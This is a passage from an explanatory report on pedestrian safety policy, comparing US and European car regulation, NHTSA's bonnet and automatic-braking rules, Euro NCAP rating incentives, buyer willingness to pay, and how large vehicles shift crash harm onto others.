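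A trade deal between the United States and the European Union could weaken these protections. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (August 2025) said that the two sides intended to recognise each other's car standards. If they did so fully, American vehicles could be sold in Europe without passing the European pedestrian tests. ETSC's *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe’s roads* (2025) called mutual recognition a political choice to put trade ahead of lives.

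The clause stated an intention and did not change the law. Argus Media's *EU holds line on car CO2 goals ahead of US talks* (2025) reported that any change to car standards would require amending EU legislation, and that the coming talks would probably focus on how each side tests and certifies cars.

There is little sign that the EU has since acted on the clause. Its governments approved two regulations in June 2026 to carry out the deal, but these dealt with tariffs (EUbusiness, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, 2026). In late November the Commission was still urging Washington to respect the agreed 15 percent ceiling on tariffs (Gaveas, *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*, 2026). The EU may even become stricter on large American pickups. *Why American Vehicles Like The F-150 May Soon Be Unwelcome In Europe* (Fogel, 2026) describes possible changes that could make them difficult or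 impossible to import.

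## Why has the United States not required cars to protect pedestrians?

The United States will require new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians, but not before 2029. It has no standard requiring the front of a car to be less dangerous to people it hits. NHTSA proposed one for bumpers in 1981, planned one for bonnets in 1991 and proposed one for bonnets in 2024. Doubts about cost and feasibility largely explain why the early efforts failed, but they don't explain the later delay well, because Europe and Japan had by then required carmakers to do much of the work.

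### Pedestrian deaths since 2009

In 2024, 7,080 pedestrians died in American traffic crashes, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety*. Deaths peaked at more than 7,500 a year in 2021 and 2022. The Governors Highway Safety Association's preliminary count for 2025, based on state figures, is 6,732. Kuntzman (2026), in *Pedestrian Fatalities Drop Again, But More Needs To Be Done*, reports that this is 7 percent fewer than the year before but roughly 70 percent more than in 2009, which puts the 2009 total at around 4,000.

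TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives a lower figure of 6,529 pedestrian deaths for 2025. Its figure for 2020 is also below NHTSA's, so TRIP may count deaths more narrowly. Total road deaths fell by another 4.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, but Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026) notes that the early estimate has no separate figure for pedestrians.

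NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024) reports that between 2000 and 2020, deaths among occupants of passenger vehicles fell 21 percent, from 32,225 to 25,536, while pedestrian deaths rose 37 percent, from 4,739 to 6,516.

Pedestrian deaths rose by about 43 percent between 2008 and 2018, and more walking probably doesn't explain the increase. GAO's *Pedestrian Safety* (2020) cites a census survey in which about 3.8 million people walked to work in 2010 and 4 million in 2018, a difference within the survey's margin of error. The survey leaves out walks for leisure and errands, though, so it counts only some of the walking people do.

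*Pedestrian Safety and Vehicle Regulatory Capture* (Lewis, 2026) reports that pedestrian deaths in western Europe fell 23 percent between 2010 and 2019, but the figure may cover all road deaths. It is safer to say that European roads became less deadly while pedestrian deaths rose in the United States. This contrast doesn't show how much Europe's pedestrian law contributed, because the two places differ in too many other ways.

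### The plans NHTSA dropped

In January 1981 NHTSA proposed limiting the force that a bumper could exert on an adult's lower leg in a 20 mph crash, which would have required carmakers to use softer bumpers. NHTSA eventually decided that softer bumpers were not practicable and ended the project in 1991.

That August NHTSA held a public meeting about a different plan, a standard for head impacts on the bonnet. Every manufacturer replied that complying would take at least some major redesign. NHTSA was also unsure of the benefits. It thought enforcement, better roads and technology to avoid crashes might help instead, and dropped the plan.

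NHTSA did regulate some dangers to people outside the car. It required rear-view cameras, banned sharp edges on outside mirrors and set standards for the stop arms on school buses. It also kept researching pedestrian injuries and helped write the United Nations' 2008 regulation on pedestrian safety. A country that votes for such a regulation must start its own process for adopting it, but does not have to complete it. NHTSA started that process in 2024.

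NHTSA was also slow to change its safety ratings. In 2015 it proposed adding pedestrian tests to its New Car Assessment Program, and by April 2020 it still had not decided whether to do so. GAO criticised it for having no documented process, with milestones, for changing the ratings. Nine carmakers told GAO it was hard to develop new products without knowing what NHTSA intended.

GAO also found that NHTSA did not consistently collect details of the type and severity of pedestrians' injuries. NHTSA had begun a pilot programme in 2018 to get better data, but had no plan for judging whether to expand it. GAO recommended that NHTSA write such a plan, decide on the pedestrian tests and document how it changes the ratings. The Department of Transportation agreed to all three. NHTSA adopted pedestrian ratings in November 2024, then postponed them to 2027 models (NHTSA, 2025). It has now published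 the first results in *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*.

### The 2024 proposal for bonnets

In September 2024 NHTSA proposed FMVSS 228, which would limit head injuries from the bonnet and the tops of the wings beside it. It would cover cars, SUVs, pickups, vans and small buses weighing up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded, except those with very short fronts.

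Testers would work out where a head might land by stretching a wire from the ground below the bumper, up the front of the car and back along the bonnet. At 25 mph, a pedestrian's head tends to strike about as far along the wire as the person is tall. Testers would draw a line 1.7 metres along the wire. They would fire a 3.5 kg headform, about the weight of a six-year-old's head, at the area in front of the line, and a 4.5 kg headform, about the weight of a man's head, at the area behind it.

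The head injury score would have to stay below 1,000 over an area equal to at least two-thirds of the bonnet, and below 1,700 in the rest of the test area. The looser limit allows for places where hard parts lie close beneath the metal. NHTSA links a score of 1,000 to an 11 percent risk of severe brain injury, and 1,700 to a 36 percent risk. The headform weights and limits match those in the EU's 2009 law. Unlike that law, FMVSS 228 would not test for leg injuries.

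Many cars sold in America share their designs with models sold abroad and already meet the international head test. NHTSA was more concerned about vehicles designed for the American market, including nearly all pickups and large SUVs, which made up about 22 percent of sales in 2020. These vehicles can probably pass too. Researchers tested a 2003 Dodge Ram and a 2005 Chevrolet Silverado, and neither exceeded the proposed limits.

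| NHTSA's estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Deaths prevented each year | 67.4 |
| Cost for each passenger car | $2.86–$3.50 |
| Cost for each light truck, SUV or van | $3.29–$4.08 |
| Total cost each year | $49–60 million |
| Value of the benefits each year | $530–654 million |

The range comes from using two rates to discount future costs and benefits. NHTSA also accounted for the injuries that some people saved by the new bonnets would still suffer. The benefits are about 11 times the costs, so a buyer who understood them would want the feature if they valued a stranger's safety at least about 9 percent as much as their own. Dividing the cost by the raw number of lives saved gave a threshold of about 5 percent.

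Even so, 67 lives is about 1 percent of annual pedestrian deaths. In crashes at 25 mph, the head hits the top of the bonnet in roughly 15 percent of deaths. NHTSA also left out of its estimate the deaths that automatic braking should prevent, and many cars already have suitable bonnets. The standard would be good value, but it would not come close to reversing the rise in deaths since 2009.

The comment period closed in November 2024, and NHTSA appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. Under the proposed timetable, a rule published at the end of 2026 would apply from September 2029.

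### Automatic braking and the 2016 promise

Engineers first developed automatic emergency braking (AEB) to stop a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, which protects the car's own occupants and saves the owner a repair bill. In a 2016 agreement, 20 carmakers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that they would fit AEB to at least 95 percent of their vehicles. The later federal rule, FMVSS 127, requires much more, including braking for pedestrians, which the agreement did not cover.

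| | 2016 agreement | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for a vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid a collision at up to 62 mph |
| Braking for pedestrians | None | Detect them in daylight and darkness, and brake at up to 45 mph |
| Share of new vehicles | 95 percent | All |
| Final deadline | 2026 | September 2029 for most carmakers |

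The carmakers kept their promise. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that Stellantis fulfilled the last part by fitting automatic emergency braking to all the heavier vehicles it built in the year to August 2026. The agreement had set an easy standard for a feature that buyers had their own reasons to want.

Pedestrian detection spread as well. In the 2019 model year, about 60 percent of the vehicles from 13 carmakers offered some technology for avoiding crashes with pedestrians, often as an option. By 2024, NHTSA estimated that about 87 percent of new vehicles had pedestrian AEB. IIHS partly credits the pedestrian braking test it introduced in 2019. Adding pedestrian detection probably cost little, since the same cameras and radar can detect both cars and people. This is evidence against a strict version of the claim that protecting third parties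 requires a law, although carmakers had known since 2021 that a mandate was coming.

Congress had ordered a rule on automatic emergency braking, and in 2024 NHTSA made it cover pedestrians as well as vehicles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider. In November 2024 NHTSA corrected an error in one pedestrian test and clarified the requirements for warning signals, but denied the other requests. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes the Alliance's president calling the decision "disastrous". He predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety for drivers or pedestrians.

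The Alliance challenged the rule in court on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The new administration asked the court to suspend the case while it reviewed the rule, and the court agreed.

### The two-year delay

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published. The legal deadline remains 2029 until NHTSA issues a new rule, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound final.

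NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, cars had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for evidence on cars that brake when nothing is in the way. Such braking can be dangerous as well as annoying, and it may lead drivers to trust and value the system less.

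Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, called the delay unnecessary. Chase heads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition that includes consumer groups and insurers. She argued that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB). She also found it odd that the government was speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking, while giving makers of ordinary cars more time.

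The 90 percent figure is not conclusive, because a system could satisfy the 2016 agreement and still fall far short of the new rule. NHTSA's tests are more relevant, but they measured cars built about four years before the deadline, and carmakers could still improve their cars. IIHS says carmakers responded well when it introduced a harder test for braking behind other vehicles in 2024.

The trouble in low light matters most for pedestrians, since about 75 percent of pedestrians killed in 2018 died after dark, according to GAO. A delay would therefore postpone the requirement in the conditions where pedestrians most need it. It might also slow the improvements NHTSA is waiting for, as earlier delays slowed work on airbags.

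### Were the costs too high?

NHTSA's doubts in 1991 were reasonable, because it did not know how many lives a bonnet standard would save and the whole industry was forecasting expensive redesigns. By 2024, cars on the road already included much of the redesign. Even if NHTSA's cost estimates were ten times too low, the benefits would still slightly exceed the costs.

The case for requiring softer bumpers is more doubtful. NHTSA gave up on them as impracticable in 1991, and the EU later relaxed its strictest leg tests, partly because some kinds of car could not pass them. But doubts about bumpers are no reason to exempt the rest of the car.

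### Drivers, roads and large trucks

Some people think cars are the wrong place to look for a solution. The governors' association asks for better roads, education and police enforcement against dangerous driving. NHTSA's advice to pedestrians includes "Do not rely on others to keep you safe". General Motors took a similar position in the 1950s.

There is good evidence that roads and behaviour affect pedestrian deaths. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, found that most pedestrian deaths in cities happen on main roads with heavy, fast traffic. GAO found that deaths rose more in crashes above 30 mph than in slower ones. A bonnet designed for a 25 mph impact may do little to protect someone hit at 50 mph.

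But a government can improve roads and cars at the same time. Sweden lowered speed limits and moved walkways away from its fastest roads, and its road deaths fell from 772 in 1990 to 204 in 2020, by Lewis's figures. From 2005 it also applied the EU's pedestrian tests to new car designs. Driver error is a reason to want automatic emergency braking (AEB), which works when the driver has failed to brake. The view that behaviour matters more can justify spending most of the money on roads, but not refusing a $4 improvement to the bonnet.

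The popularity of large vehicles is a political obstacle to pedestrian protection rules. Pickups, SUVs and vans grew from 52 percent of light vehicle sales in 2011 to 77 percent in 2020. Full-size pickups from Ford, Chevrolet and Ram were the three best-selling models in 2022. Millions of owners, as well as manufacturers, would resist any rule that made such vehicles smaller or lowered their bonnets.

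FMVSS 228 would do neither. Since older pickups have passed the head test, owners might never notice the change. The boom in large vehicles also came too late to explain why NHTSA gave up in 1991. It better explains why nobody has limited vehicle size than why there is no bonnet standard.

### An agency for car buyers

The legal scholar Gregory Shill argues that American regulators treat vehicle safety as consumer protection, which leaves out the people a vehicle might hit. The 1972 definition of crashworthiness, which covered only a car's passengers, supports this view. Even NHTSA's proposal for FMVSS 228 described the agency's standards as a minimum level of safety that new vehicles must provide "to every purchaser".

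The law allowed a broader view. The Safety Act defines motor vehicle safety as protecting "the public", and in 1981 NHTSA evidently thought it had the power to regulate bumpers to protect pedestrians. Shill's argument works best for the ratings, which exist to help people choose a car. NHTSA could give a vehicle five stars for protecting its occupants without assessing what it would do to a pedestrian.

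NHTSA now says that ratings are not enough. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, and rear-view cameras reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while the government promoted them through its ratings. Stability control mainly helps the buyer, so NHTSA has good reason to expect ratings to leave at least as large a gap for softer bonnets, which protect pedestrians.

### How much did the industry influence the outcome?

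Lewis blames regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. NHTSA dropped its bonnet plan after carmakers objected, and the first Trump administration suspended work on pedestrian ratings to "reduce regulatory burden". Carmakers then fought the automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule and are close to winning a delay.

These events show that carmakers influenced NHTSA, but they do not prove that the industry captured it. An agency is supposed to consider objections, and some of those raised in 1991 were sound. NHTSA also adopted the automatic emergency braking rule and kept it largely intact despite the industry's protests. Carmakers also failed to stop the airbag requirement, which they had fought for much longer.

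Most of NHTSA's pedestrian plans never became rules, which made them easier to abandon than the requirement for automatic restraints such as airbags. That requirement was final by the time the Reagan administration tried to abandon it, so an insurer could sue, and the courts made the government justify its decision. New administrations could simply leave the pedestrian proposals unfinished. NHTSA published the bumper proposal two days after Reagan took office, proposed pedestrian ratings late in Barack Obama's second term, and proposed FMVSS 228 four months before Trump returned to office.

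FMVSS 127 is the exception because NHTSA finished it. The Trump administration has had to publish its reasons for delaying the rule and invite the public to challenge them.

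## Will buyers pay to protect people outside the car?

There is little sign that buyers will pay for pedestrian protection on its own, but they do pay for it as part of a rating they want for themselves. For twelve years Euro NCAP gave cars a separate star rating for pedestrian protection, and scores improved slowly. In 2009 it made pedestrian protection a condition of its top overall rating, and scores rose noticeably within a year. Carmakers were also preparing for European law at the time, so not all of the improvement was due to the rating.

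### Twelve years of separate stars

From 1997, Euro NCAP rated cars for pedestrian protection, using impact tests similar to those later written into EU law. A car could earn up to 36 points. Fewer than 10 points earned at most one star, 10 to 18 earned two, 19 to 27 three, and 28 or more four.

Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues report in *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP* that in 1997, 30 percent of cars earned one star for pedestrian protection and 70 percent earned two. They thought these early scores owed more to coincidence than to engineering. By 2007, 65 percent of cars still earned two stars and only 19 percent earned three. The EU's pedestrian law had applied to new designs since October 2005, so the stars were not the only reason for this modest progress.

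Some carmakers showed that car fronts could be made much safer for pedestrians. Pastor's *Correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP pedestrian* lists pedestrian scores for about 200 cars. The 2005 Citroën C6 earned 28 points and the 2006 Honda Civic 24, while the 2004 BMW 5 Series earned 2 and the 2003 Audi TT 0. BMW and Audi evidently did not expect to lose many customers over those scores.

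Dealers could ignore a car's bad pedestrian result because they could advertise its adult occupant stars. In *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP* (2008), van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, conceded that success in protecting adult occupants was hiding slower progress for pedestrians, and set out his plan for fixing this.

### One rating for everybody

Euro NCAP introduced its overall rating on 18 February 2009, as it announced in *New Rating to Play Starring Role in Improving Car Safety* (2009). Each car received a percentage for adult occupants (A), child occupants (C), pedestrians (P) and safety equipment such as stability control (S). Euro NCAP then combined them:

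overall score = 0.5A + 0.2C + 0.2P + 0.1S

In 2009 a car needed an overall score of 70 percent for five stars. That requirement alone would not have made carmakers protect pedestrians. The Volkswagen Golf scored 97 percent for adult occupants, 84 for child occupants, 61 for pedestrians and 71 for safety assistance systems, which gave a weighted total of 84.6 percent. With no pedestrian points it would still have scored 72.4 percent, enough for five stars.

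Euro NCAP therefore also set a minimum score for each area. A Golf with no pedestrian points would have fallen to one star. For five stars, the pedestrian minimum was 25 percent in 2009 and 40 percent in 2010, and was due to reach 60 percent in 2012. The increase was gradual because van Ratingen feared that a sudden change would discourage carmakers from taking part. He had applied the planned rules to 127 recent cars with four or five stars for adult protection, estimating some missing results. The number of cars earning five stars would have been 21 under the 2009 rules, 4 under the 2010 rules and 0 under the 2012 rules.

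The minimum changes what the buyer is paying for. In the earlier model, a softer front sells only if αt, the value the buyer puts on protecting strangers, exceeds its cost *c*. Now let *V* be the extra amount a buyer would pay for a five-star car over a four-star one. If the softer front is all that the car lacks, it pays for itself when

αt + V > c.

A buyer with an α of zero will still pay for the softer front if *V* is large enough. The European Commission expected its revised fronts to cost less than €100 a car if they had no pop-up bonnet, so a fifth star worth €100 to the buyer would cover the cost.

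The drawback for buyers is that the stars now tell them less about their own safety. The Chevrolet Cruze scored 96 percent for adult protection in 2009, behind only the Golf, but 34 percent for pedestrians. It earned five stars that year, but Parkers, a British car-buying guide, pointed out that it would have earned four under the 2010 rules, as would the Peugeot 5008 and Citroën DS3. Someone who cared only about surviving a crash would have had no reason to avoid the Cruze. Euro NCAP still publishes the separate percentages, so such a buyer could check them, but much of the combined rating's influence comes from people who look only at the stars.

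### How the scores moved

| Year | Pedestrian stars | Pedestrian results |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Separate | No car above two stars |
| 2007 | Separate | 19% of cars with three stars |
| 2008 | Separate | Barely 25% above two stars |
| 2009 | Part of overall rating | 33% at the old three-star level; average 16.8 points |
| 2010 | Part of overall rating | Average 19.1 points |

The 2008 figure comes from Euro NCAP (2010), which also gives results for 48 cars in its review of 2009. Sixteen of them reached the level that would have earned three stars under the old system. The test and its scoring had not changed, although the mix of models had. Adult protection still scored much higher, averaging 86 percent compared with 47 percent for pedestrians.

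The 2009 minimum was easy to meet, since even the worst of the 48 cars, the Volvo C30, scored 26 percent. Fourteen of the 48 would have missed the harder 2010 minimum. The average then rose by 2.3 points in one year. BMW's 5 Series earned 28 points in 2010, compared with 2 for its predecessor, but Citroën's C4 fell from 22 points in 2004 to 15 in 2010.

The rating is a plausible cause of the 2010 rise, because no new legal test for car fronts took effect that year. But a new car takes several years to design, and until 2009 the strict second phase of the EU's pedestrian law was due in September 2010. Engineers working on a 2010 model had therefore probably spent years expecting a legal requirement that never took effect.

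Australia partly avoids this problem because it had ratings but no law on pedestrian impacts. The government withdrew a proposed rule in 2011. *Trends in Pedestrian Protection for Vehicles Rated by Australasian NCAP* (Paine et al., 2019) found that average scores still rose from 7.5 points in 2001 to 18 in 2011 and 25 in 2017. The tests became harder over this period, so cars probably improved by more than the scores indicate.

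Most cars sold in Australia are also sold in Europe or Japan, where pedestrian laws do apply. But a car that only just passes the international pedestrian regulation earns about 18 points, so these laws do not readily explain the average score of 25. Paine and colleagues credit most of the later improvement to ratings. Two of them had tested cars for years and noticed that many carmakers had appointed specialist pedestrian engineers, who came to watch the tests.

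Australasia's rating program made pedestrian protection count towards its overall stars in 2012. The average pedestrian score had been rising by about one point a year, and afterwards it rose only slightly faster. That isn't surprising, since the cars were designed mainly with European ratings and laws in mind.

In Australia, the mining company BHP began in 2012 to require five-star vehicles for its own light fleet and for contractors on its sites. This gave carmakers a reason to soften their bonnets, whether or not BHP was thinking about pedestrians.

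Euro NCAP at first set easier pedestrian requirements for tall vehicles, after the industry argued that pedestrian protection was hard to design into them. Soon afterwards, according to Paine and colleagues, the Ford Ranger pickup earned the highest pedestrian score the program had yet given.

### Do better scores mean fewer injuries?

Carmakers could in principle raise a pedestrian score without helping real pedestrians. An early European project found no link between star ratings and injuries in police records from Britain, France and Germany, but it covered only cars from the first years of testing.

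Strandroth and colleagues had better injury data, from Swedish hospitals. They studied 488 pedestrians hit by the fronts of rated cars between 2003 and 2010, on roads with limits up to 50 km/h. For each person they estimated the risk of death or a permanent impairment of at least 10 percent, on a scale that insurers use. The average risk was 14.8 percent for people hit by one-star cars and 9.2 percent for those hit by two-star cars, a reduction of 38 percent. On faster roads there was no significant difference. Only 13 people had been hit by three-star cars, too few to measure the benefit of a really good front.

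The same study also covers brake assist, which the EU's 2009 rules relied on heavily. Pedestrians hit by cars with brake assist were only 2 to 5 percent better off on the impairment measures than those hit by cars without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The European Commission's forecast of a large benefit could still be right, because the researchers had to guess which cars had brake assist from whether they had stability control, and a study of injured people cannot count the collisions that better braking prevented.

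Pastor used a much larger set of German police records, covering 7,576 crashes from 2009 to 2011. He included only pedestrians aged 6 to 64 who were crossing urban roads, and adjusted for light conditions and engine size. In a typical daytime crash, a pedestrian hit by a car with 5 points had a 0.58 percent chance of dying, compared with 0.37 percent for a car with 22 points. The chance of serious injury fell from 27.4 to 22.9 percent.

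Pastor also tried to separate the rating's effect from the law's. He could tell which cars had to comply because Germany changed its numbering of approved designs in October 2005, just when the pedestrian law began to apply to new designs. He found no significant effect from the law's first phase. This is limited evidence against the law, because his analysis included both compliance and test scores. If the law led a carmaker to fit a softer bonnet, the car's score would rise too, and the analysis could attribute the benefit to the score instead of the law. Three-quarters of the rated cars complied with the law, which made the two effects even harder to separate.

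The benefit for the whole population is also smaller than the comparison between individual cars suggests. Pastor estimated that if every car in Germany had scored 22 points, about 6 percent fewer pedestrians would have died in collisions with cars and 9 percent fewer would have been seriously injured. Many of the remaining casualties were over 64 or were hit on rural roads, where he assumed cars travel too fast for a softer front to help.

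Later Swedish work suggests that the best car fronts give pedestrians more protection. *Correlation Between Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results and Injury Severity*, by Strandroth, Sternlund and colleagues, found that head injuries fell the most, by 80 to 90 percent depending on the level of impairment. Some of the improvement may not come from the fronts, because newer cars may differ in other ways, such as how hard they brake.

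### The American pass mark

The United States has adopted Euro NCAP's tests but not its combined rating. In November 2024, NHTSA (2024) decided to add pedestrian protection to its ratings as a pass-or-fail result. A car that fails can still earn five stars.

Carmakers test their own vehicles and send NHTSA the results, which can come from computer simulations if physical tests support them. NHTSA buys some of the vehicles and checks them. It repeats ten of the head impacts and uses any differences to correct the carmaker's head score. It replaces the carmaker's leg results with its own. Half the points are for the head and a quarter each for the upper and lower leg. The pass mark is 60 percent, the same as the pedestrian minimum Euro NCAP set for five stars in 2012.

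The ratings were due to start with 2026 models. In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for a delay of at least a year, and NHTSA agreed to one year. The carmakers had a good case, because NHTSA had not yet published the test procedures. They also objected, correctly, that a pass mark gives buyers little to compare and carmakers little reason to make gradual improvements. A carmaker gains nothing in the ratings by raising a car's score from 30 to 55 percent, or from 60 to 90.

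NHTSA replied that pass marks had worked before. In *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), it reported that the share of vehicles with a passing forward collision warning rose from 6 percent in 2011 to 92 percent in 2023. For a type of automatic braking, the share rose from under 5 percent to over 80 percent in about six years. NHTSA saw no reason to expect a different outcome for pedestrian protection. But unlike a softer bonnet, both features help drivers avoid damaging their own cars. Most carmakers had also promised the government that they would fit automatic braking, and there is no such promise for softer bonnets.

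NHTSA published the first results on 18 September 2026, in *Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle Models*. It reported that 102 models from 10 manufacturers had passed, but not which carmakers had submitted nothing or how many models had failed, so the pass rate is unknown. Buyers have to look up each model to find a yellow box showing whether it passed, failed, is awaiting a result or was not submitted. A carmaker that expects a bad result can choose not to submit one, so "not submitted" may be more common than "failed" among the worst vehicles.

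Models sold only in America are the most likely to do badly. NHTSA had earlier put nine vehicles, including SUVs and pickups, through Euro NCAP's tests. The study's summary, reproduced by Safe Home Alabama (2019), describes models also sold in Europe as "markedly better" for pedestrians in every size class tested. Their makers knew how to build a safer front and did so for markets that measured or required it. Large pickups may also score poorly on the leg tests. A vehicle that earned no leg points would fail even with a perfect head score, so a pickup could meet NHTSA's proposed bonnet standard and still fail the rating.

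Some Americans want this information. Streetsblog USA's *‘Stars On Cars’ Rating System Will Finally Grade How Safe Vehicles Are* reports that more than 45,000 people signed a petition by Families for Safe Streets, a group founded by people who had lost relatives in crashes. But they didn't have to pay anything to sign, and it is too early to know whether the yellow box affects sales.

The 2021 infrastructure law already requires NHTSA to count features that protect pedestrians and cyclists toward a vehicle's overall rating, and NHTSA has said that the pass mark is temporary. If a car needed a minimum pedestrian-protection score to earn five stars, American carmakers would face the same incentive as European ones.

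### An American award that already combines the two

The insurers' institute, IIHS, has used a similar incentive for automatic braking. It introduced a pedestrian braking test in 2019, and in 2020 it began requiring a good daylight result for its Top Safety Pick awards, which also depend on crash tests of occupant protection. By 2022, pedestrian braking was available on nearly nine in ten of the new models it evaluated, according to Carrier Management (2022), an insurance trade publication.

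Carmakers had improved what IIHS measured, much as they had with the driver's side in its small overlap crash test. Most pedestrian deaths happen after dark, but only 4 of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating in IIHS's new night test, and more than half earned a basic rating or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022).

IIHS still links occupant and pedestrian protection in its awards. Under the rules in *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), a car needs at least an acceptable pedestrian result for the basic award and a good one for the higher award. A Honda sales sheet (2026) advertises the company's awards and its eleven models with five government stars, and mentions the pedestrian test in a footnote.

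### What people say they would buy

Sales are the best evidence of what buyers will pay for safety, as with Ford's seat belts, but carmakers do not usually sell a softer bonnet to protect pedestrians as a separately priced option. Researchers have therefore mostly had to ask people what they would pay. People in the Örebro survey said they would pay at most about half as much for a friend's safety as for their own, and they would presumably pay less for a stranger's.

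*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys about a much harsher choice, with 1,928 participants in the United States. Participants imagined a self-driving car that could save pedestrians only by swerving and killing its own passenger. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76 percent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, only 23 percent approved of the sacrifice when it would save just one pedestrian.

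The researchers then asked 259 people to imagine riding with a family member and to rate how likely they would be to buy each car, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save a larger number of pedestrians. Participants still considered the second car more moral and wanted other people to drive it.

These answers imply a low α. Someone who would rather save two people in the car than ten outside it values each stranger at less than a fifth of a passenger. A buyer with that α would not choose the EU's revised fronts, which had a threshold of 29 percent, though they might choose NHTSA's bonnet standard, which had a threshold of 9 percent. But refusing to buy a machine that might deliberately kill your child is different from refusing to pay a few dollars for a softer bonnet, so the experiment probably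 overstates how selfish buyers are about ordinary pedestrian protection.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran a final survey of 393 people to test whether a law would solve the problem. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without government regulation and 21 if the government required cars to sacrifice passengers to save more lives. They warned that such a law could lead to more deaths overall if it kept people from switching to safer cars. The warning applies to rules that make buyers give up some of their own safety. A softer bonnet doesn't make the buyer less safe, and its small cost is unlikely to keep anyone from buying a car.

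## Does making occupants safer put other people in danger?

Making occupants safer can put other people in danger. Large vehicles protect their occupants partly by shifting harm to whoever they hit, so *t*, the benefit to third parties in the earlier model, becomes negative. Some economists also argue that people drive less carefully when they feel safe. The evidence for the first effect is strong, but the second is probably much smaller than its best-known advocate claimed in 1975.

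### Why each buyer wants the bigger vehicle

Light trucks, the American category for SUVs, pickups and vans, grew from 20 percent of US vehicle production in 1975 to 75 percent, according to Streetsblog's *Six Reasons Why SUVs and Pick-Ups Are So Deadly* (2024). Over the last 30 years the average American vehicle also became eight inches taller and 1,000 pounds heavier. Saylor's *The Road to Transportation Justice* describes a 2003 Senate hearing where witnesses said that people were buying light trucks for protection, and that light trucks did protect their occupants better, apart from their tendency to roll over.

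In a 2002 draft called *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, the economist Michelle White (2002) imagines a town with ten two-vehicle crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $10 if both are heavy and $25 if there is one of each. If *h* is the share of heavy vehicles, the average cost of a crash is

10h² + 15(1 − h)² + 50h(1 − h).

With only light vehicles, the town loses $150 a year. As people switch to heavy ones, the annual loss rises, and it peaks at $190 when 40 percent of vehicles are heavy. It doesn't fall back to $150 until 80 percent are heavy, and it drops to $100 when all of them are.

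To see why people switch, suppose the people in the light vehicle bear $21 of the $25 cost of a mixed crash, and people in two similar vehicles split the cost equally. The table shows what a crash costs the buyer.

| Buyer's vehicle | Other vehicle is light | Other vehicle is heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Light | $7.50 | $21 |
| Heavy | $4 | $5 |

The heavy vehicle is better for the buyer no matter what everyone else drives. The first person to switch saves $3.50 in a crash and costs the other driver an extra $13.50. Once others have switched, people still driving light cars have a strong reason to switch to protect themselves.

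In this example, drivers are better off once everyone has switched to heavy vehicles, but pedestrians cannot protect themselves the same way. Suppose the town also has ten crashes a year with pedestrians, which cost $10 each with a light vehicle and $17 with a heavy one. Replacing all the light vehicles with heavy ones then saves drivers $50 and costs pedestrians $70.

The published version, White (2004), estimates that for every million light trucks that replace cars, between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists die each year. For each fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoid, there are at least 4.3 more fatal crashes involving others. Leaving price aside, a buyer who knew this would turn down the larger vehicle only if they valued a stranger's life at about 23 percent or more of their own.

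The draft used police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999, including about 14,000 with pedestrians or cyclists, and adjusted for factors such as darkness, speeding and road type. Its results were less one-sided. Pickups and vans caused 2.6 fatal crashes for each one their occupants avoided, but SUVs caused only 0.44. The SUV figure is uncertain because SUV occupants died in only 16 of the two-vehicle crashes in the sample. Both kinds of vehicle prevented more serious-injury crashes for their own occupants than they caused for others.

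Liability does little to discourage heavy vehicles. As White explains, courts usually make drivers pay only if they drove carelessly, and the standard of care is the same for pickups and small cars. Someone who drives a pickup properly therefore pays nothing for the extra damage it does. In states with no-fault systems, people in light cars bear more of their own losses. Insurers would charge more for heavy vehicles if they expected to pay out more for them, but most states required only low coverage, commonly $25,000.

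### Weight in crashes between vehicles

When a moving vehicle of mass *M* hits something stationary of mass *m* and the two move on together, the struck object suddenly gains a speed of

v × M / (M + m).

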